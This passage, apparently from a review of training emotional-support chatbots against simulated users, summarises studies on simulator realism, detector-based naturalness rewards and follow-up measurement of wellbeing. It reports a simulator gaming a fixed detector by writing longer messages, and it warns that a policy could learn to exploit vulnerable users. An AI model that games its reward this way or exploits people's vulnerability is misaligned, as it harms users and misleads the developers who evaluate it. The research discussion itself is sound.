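Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a detector to distinguish real users from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator when the detector classified it as real. With a fixed detector, the simulator earned the maximum reward for naturalness within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. The team then retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest messages. In the final tests, 46.2% of the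 simulator's conversations both conveyed the user's task and passed as natural, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A developer could update a mood scorer in a similar way, but would need real people's reactions to the policy's latest replies.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used something close to such reactions. They trained a simulator on conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They also trained it to show 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as hiding its goal, changing its requirements and refusing to clarify. Chatbots trained with this simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators than chatbots trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

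The researchers built these three simulators for general chat, forum discussion and task-solving assistants, not for emotional support. The closest work in emotional support is Heo and colleagues' simulator based on Reddit support groups, but they used it to test chatbots, not to train them. Making a simulated user harder is not enough by itself, since RLVER's policy succeeded too rarely with Wang and colleagues' harder user to learn from it. People's own reports of their reactions could make a simulator more accurate rather than just stricter.

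More realistic simulated users could also make one exploit more dangerous. If they showed the same signs of susceptibility as vulnerable people, a policy that had learned to exploit them would be better at identifying vulnerable people among real users.

### Measuring how people are afterwards

Like the mood score, CARE's criteria, the agreement penalties and *EMPA*'s three needs cover only the conversation itself. None of them measures whether the woman who ignored her sister's calls ever called back, or how she felt a month later.

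Jiao and colleagues propose a study that would come closer. They would use an established questionnaire to assess adolescents' emotion regulation before and after they use a chatbot, and again later to see whether any improvement lasted. They would also measure resilience and self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to cope. They don't report having run the study.

Such measurements would be too slow to provide the reward for every conversation. An RLVER run with 32 conversations per step would need more than 11,000 follow-ups by step 350. A smaller study could still show which replies made people feel better at once and which were followed by better coping, and developers could use the results to correct the simulator's scores. An easier option would be to simulate Tom's next meeting with Priya and include its outcome in the reward. Training could then favor replies that mention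 the late figures, but the outcome would still be a language model's guess.
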